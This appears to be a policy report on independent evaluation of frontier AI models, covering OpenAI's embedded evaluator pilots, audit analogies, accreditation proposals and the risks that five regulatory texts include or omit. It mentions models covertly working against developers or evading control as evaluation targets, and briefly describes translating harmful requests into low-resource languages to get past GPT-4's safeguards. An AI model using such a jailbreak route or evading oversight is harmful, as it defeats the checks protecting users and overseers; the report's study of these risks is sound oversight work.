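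OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably. They join in time for the December deadline that the White House accord sets for hiring an auditor.

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They are looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

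Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, but Apollo can't find a record of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers that the company declined and that this limited its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the engineer said.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, and takes no payment for the review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material, though Transluce will report what it asked for and didn't get.

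The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, the worst incident so far, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about that kind of model.

METR's terms give it more freedom in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is less clearly an evaluator, since it reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire said no.

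Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both points are fair, but OpenAI is writing the first standard for its own inspectors, and other developers may copy it.

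Evaluators can't stop a model's release, but Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety decisions.

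It is unclear how readily the committee would use that power. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking when the committee learned of the July incidents, what part it played in overseeing the independent auditors, and whether OpenAI had ever rejected the committee's recommendations.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

Financial auditing has long had a similar problem. A company that sells shares to the public must have its accounts audited, and it pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added several safeguards to the existing ones.

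| Safeguard | Financial audit of US listed companies | Evaluation of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | States license accountants; audit firms must register with a federal oversight board | None |
| Liability | Investors can sue over some false audit reports | No special rule |
| Rotation | The lead partner must step down after five years | No legal rule; OpenAI's protocols mention "cool off periods" |
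| Oversight board | Inspects audit firms and can punish them | None |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
| Access | Required by law; officers may not mislead the auditor | Negotiated |
| Yardstick | Shared accounting rules | Mostly the developer's own claims and framework |

Access is probably the most important difference between financial auditing and AI evaluation. An accounting firm that loses a client can find another among thousands of listed companies, all of which must open their books to an auditor. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an evaluator that annoys OpenAI may lose its only access to some of the world's most capable models. Rotating lead partners, as accounting firms do, would do little to reduce that risk.

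Licensing and inspection don't guarantee good audits. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it audited Enron. In 2023, two decades after the reforms that followed Enron's collapse, inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they tend to pick riskier ones. The public knows that figure because the oversight board exists, and nobody can produce a comparable one for AI evaluations.

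### Could governments accredit the verifiers?

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. This makes it harder for a company to pass with a vague promise of "robust" controls. But Apollo warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

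*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers tell a six-week pilot from a thorough inspection. They don't cover who should choose or pay the auditor, which is where accreditation schemes are most likely to go wrong.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misused its models. This protection might attract companies that would fight an ordinary regulator. But if developers can choose their certifier, each certifier has a reason to be a little more lenient than its rivals, and injured people may lose the right to sue because a lax certifier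 approved the developer. The government could withdraw that certifier's authority if it noticed the problem in time.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors to avoid that commercial pressure. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they already do when approving cloud services for government use. But the plan would cover only the government's review of AI models' hacking ability and leave other dangers to the current arrangements.

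There is good evidence that auditors' reports depend on who picks and pays them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the firms that checked their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment that began in 2009, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

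A government could copy most of the Gujarat audit system for AI. It could charge frontier developers a levy, assign the evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations are qualified, and some of their staff will have worked for the developers. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, whereas no American law sets a limit on how much a frontier model may help with pathogens.

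## Whose values do the standards carry?

Even an evaluator that a government assigned and paid would have to check a model against a list of dangers that somebody else wrote. The table below compares five such lists. They come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI), *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), President Trump's June 2026 order, China's State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), and the White House accord of September 2026, as summarised by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

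"Example" marks a danger that the EU Code requires developers to consider when they list their model's possible risks, but allows them to leave out of their full assessment.

| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 | June order | China's standard | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | If the model acts unsupervised | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
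| Models escaping human control | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | No | In part (false information) | No |
| Discrimination | Example | No | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of privacy | Example | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm to children | Example (abuse images) | No | No | Separate rules for minors | No |
| Damage to the national image | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Concentration of power | Example | No | No | No | No |
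| Harm to the environment | Example | No | No | No | No |
| Job losses | No | No | No | No | No |
| Government surveillance of citizens | No | No | No | No | No |

No danger appears in all five. Hacking comes closest, but China's standard could cover it only through a clause about content that other laws prohibit.

The EU Code looks the broadest and even mentions "non-human welfare". But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must always assess only four risks, the ones marked "yes". Any other risk has to be "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a frontier model gives women worse medical advice than men. If a small model from three years ago did the same, the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out. The Code also gives more weight to risks that spread fast, are hard to reverse or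 let a few people do great damage, which describes a cyberattack better than years of slightly worse advice.

The Code's reporting deadlines also reflect priorities, though less obviously. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report the theft of a model's weights, ten to report a death, and 15 to report a breach of fundamental rights. This order has a practical reason, since a fast warning can limit an attack that is still going on, but it still gives a company twice as long to report a death as a stolen model.

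China's standard gives some risks priority by requiring more test questions on them. Developers need at least 50 questions on each political danger and each form of discrimination, but only 20 on privacy. They also need a list of forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each political danger and 100 for each form of discrimination.

### How SB 53 counts harm

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

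- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Setting the limit at 50 people is a value judgement. An early California Assembly analysis of the bill put the limit at more than 100 people, and a later one gives the final figure of 50. The $1 billion limit for property damage stayed the same. If the limits for people and property mark equally serious harms, the first version valued each victim at $10 million and the second at $20 million. (For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024.) The legislators were probably choosing round numbers rather than pricing lives, but any law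 that sets such limits for both people and property implies some rate of exchange between them.

The property limit also favours places where property is expensive. A cyberattack that destroyed 1,000 homes worth $1.2 million each would qualify, but one that destroyed 5,000 homes worth $150,000 each would not, unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

Some harms fall below the limits no matter how many people they affect. If, over a year, a chatbot encouraged 200 users to harm themselves, each case would probably count as a separate incident, and encouragement isn't clearly one of the three kinds of conduct. If a model leaked the private conversations of 30 million people, the leak might not injure anyone or damage any property. A model that put a million people out of work wouldn't count either.

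The requirement that the model act without human oversight leaves a stranger gap. If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack that shut down a hundred hospitals, the model's actions seemingly wouldn't count as the second kind of conduct, because humans were supervising it. They wouldn't count as the first kind either, because it covers help with weapons but not with hacking. Such an attack is the main danger Trump's order was meant to address.

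SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from what it counts as a catastrophe. If the military lawfully used a model to choose targets and killed 60 civilians the model had mistaken for soldiers, those deaths wouldn't count. California may have had little choice, since a state has very limited power to regulate the federal government.

SB 53's definition specifies how large a harm must be, but not how likely. A developer could decide that a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic each year isn't "material", while a health ministry might find the same chance intolerable. The law mostly leaves the developer to make that judgement in its framework.

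### What does the public worry about?

Most Americans share the concern about losing control of AI that the standards address. About eight in ten US adults said keeping AI under human control should be an "extremely" or "very" important priority for the government, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, which none of the five lists mentions. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

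*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Trump's order, by contrast, lists "global AI dominance" among its aims (White House).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about more specific harms. It asked US adults how positive or negative they thought AI's impact would be in 13 areas over the next ten years. These six areas had the highest shares of people expecting a negative impact:

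| Area | Expect a negative impact | Where the five lists cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | China's standard; EU Code as an example |
| Children's safety online | 61% | China's rules for minors; EU Code as an example |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | Nowhere |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | China's standard; EU Code in part |
| Environmental protection | 48% | EU Code as an example |
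| Mental health and well-being | 48% | China's standard; EU Code as an example |

Annenberg asked 1,330 people about mental health in February and March, and 1,320 about the other five areas in June and July. Other surveys support the results on jobs and privacy. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten do. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

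Annenberg's survey covered 13 areas, but not pathogens, attacks on power grids or loss of control, so it can't show that people worry less about those. Hoes and Gilardi compared the two kinds of danger directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants were more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about human extinction. Reading headlines about extinction didn't make them worry less about immediate harms.

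We can't infer from these answers what a safety standard should contain. Someone can be very worried about jobs and still think unemployment insurance is a better remedy than a test of AI models. Most people have also never had to think about how a model might help someone make a pathogen, and a danger can be serious without being well known. But privacy and children's safety come up even when an expert chooses the examples. Nguyen, the former NSA official, gives both in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

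Voters don't agree on who should decide, either. In a Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. The accord gave the job to the industry and the president, the choices of a combined 39%.

### Can the public write the rules?

Besides their safety frameworks, AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Smith and colleagues call the ability to build ethical values into models "value-encoding power". Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese model that users found wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square.

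Both companies have asked the public for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The "public constitution" shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on each constitution. The model trained on the public one showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

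When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment to the model's constitution. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, so the principle was not guaranteed to last.

OpenAI carried out a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult questions, compared their choices with the Model Spec and used the disagreements to draft changes. OpenAI alone decided what to do with these changes, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others.

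Both exercises were about how a chatbot should talk to people. The Collective Intelligence Project came closer to safety standards in June 2023, when it worked with OpenAI to survey about 1,000 Americans on which AI risks mattered most to them. One of their main concerns was people relying too much on a technology they don't understand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked hacking, weapons, persuasion and models acting on their own, but not overreliance.

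A company could ask the public where to set a threshold. It could explain the pathogen trial to 100 randomly chosen people, let them question biologists and nursing students for two weekends, and then ask how large an increase in amateurs' success they would accept, such as five points or 15. They wouldn't need to know how to run the trial to decide how much danger to accept in return for a useful tool.

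Citizens' assemblies work much like this, but they need to meet before the decision is made. In early 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI in the EU. They finished in April, but the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act in March, so the assembly couldn't change its text.

Elected politicians have had more effect. Politicians and campaigners objected to the weaker third draft of the EU Code, and under the final version developers "will draw upon" risks to fundamental rights when compiling their lists. The objections probably helped, though the drafters may have had other reasons. The politicians had helped to write the AI Act, so the Commission couldn't easily ignore them.

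People outside the process can't object to standards they aren't allowed to read. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework his administration uses to review frontier models. The coalition argued that the framework "must be public".

### Countries without frontier developers

Most people live in countries that have no frontier developer and had no part in writing any of the five texts. Their concerns may also differ. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

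These countries have had some influence on diplomatic texts, such as the New Delhi declaration. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all its members. But neither the declaration nor the UN bodies can set testing requirements for developers.

Language is one example of what such countries lose when others write the standards. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong and colleagues, 2023) reported that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and trying several languages, got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. A developer could test its safeguards thoroughly in English and still sell an unsafe product in South Africa. SB 53 requires developers to publish a list of the languages a model supports, but not to test the model's safety in each one. China's standard requires test questions in every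 language a service supports. That rule would help Zulu speakers more than anything in the American texts would, but it applies only to services offered in China.

Safety work can also harm people in these countries. TIME reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which were used to train a filter to block such content. None of the five texts lists this as a danger. China's standard has several rules for data labelers, but they cover training, accuracy and security rather than the workers' welfare. If Kenyan workers had written one of these standards, it would presumably limit how much of this material a person must read in a day.

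### Do the omissions follow power?

A danger may be missing from a list because it is less severe, because nobody can test for it, or because another law already covers it, and each of these explanations fits at least one case well. An omission alone therefore doesn't show that whoever wrote the list preferred not to deal with that danger.

Governments wrote or sponsored all five texts, and none of them names surveillance by governments. This omission is the best evidence that power shaped what the standards cover. Low severity doesn't explain it, because government surveillance could affect everyone in a country. Adequate law doesn't explain it either, since Amodei argued in the Pentagon dispute that existing law hadn't kept up with such surveillance. The US government also punished Anthropic for keeping its own ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

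China's list also reflects power. Of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard, 23 were companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, yet the government's political priorities still head the list. In a note on its translation of the earlier draft, CSET wrote that *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* mainly targeted content "the Communist Party finds objectionable". That description fits criticism of the Party, but CSET's examples also include defamation and copyright infringement, which most governments prohibit.

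Severity is a better explanation for why biological weapons are on three of the lists. They could kill millions of people, and companies, campaigners and governments with quite different interests all wanted them covered. Including them costs companies money, because safeguards against misuse block some legitimate customers. Severity doesn't explain why Trump's order leaves them out, and neither does measurability, because testers can measure biological knowledge as well as hacking skill. The order gave the work largely to agencies responsible for computer security, which may explain why it produced a benchmark for computer security.

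Job losses are hard to test for. A tester can find out before release whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, which depends on employers, wages and labour law. Companies also have an obvious interest in keeping the subject out of safety standards, because replacing labour is part of what they sell, but they do discuss it in public. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. The difficulty of testing therefore seems the better explanation for leaving job losses out, although it doesn't always keep a risk out, since three of the lists include loss of control, which is also very hard to measure.

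Other California laws best explain some of the gaps in SB 53. In October 2025, the state began applying new rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools. That same month, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and gives children extra protection. These measures address harms that SB 53 leaves out, but they aren't usually called frontier safety standards.

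Still, a danger can be listed when a law already covers it. Hacking is already a crime, and Trump's order itself directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for it. A defender could say that criminal law acts too late and that an AI agent can't go to prison, but both arguments also apply to discrimination by hiring tools, since discrimination law usually acts after the harm too.

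Privacy is the hardest omission to explain in the two White House texts. It was the public's biggest worry in the Annenberg survey, the United States has no general federal privacy law, and China's standard shows that developers can test for privacy violations. AI companies benefit from the omission because they train models on huge amounts of personal data. But safety researchers who gain nothing from that data have also mostly left privacy off their lists of catastrophic risks, because leaks rarely kill anyone. Commercial interest and a narrow idea of severity could each explain the omission, and the published texts don't show which caused it.
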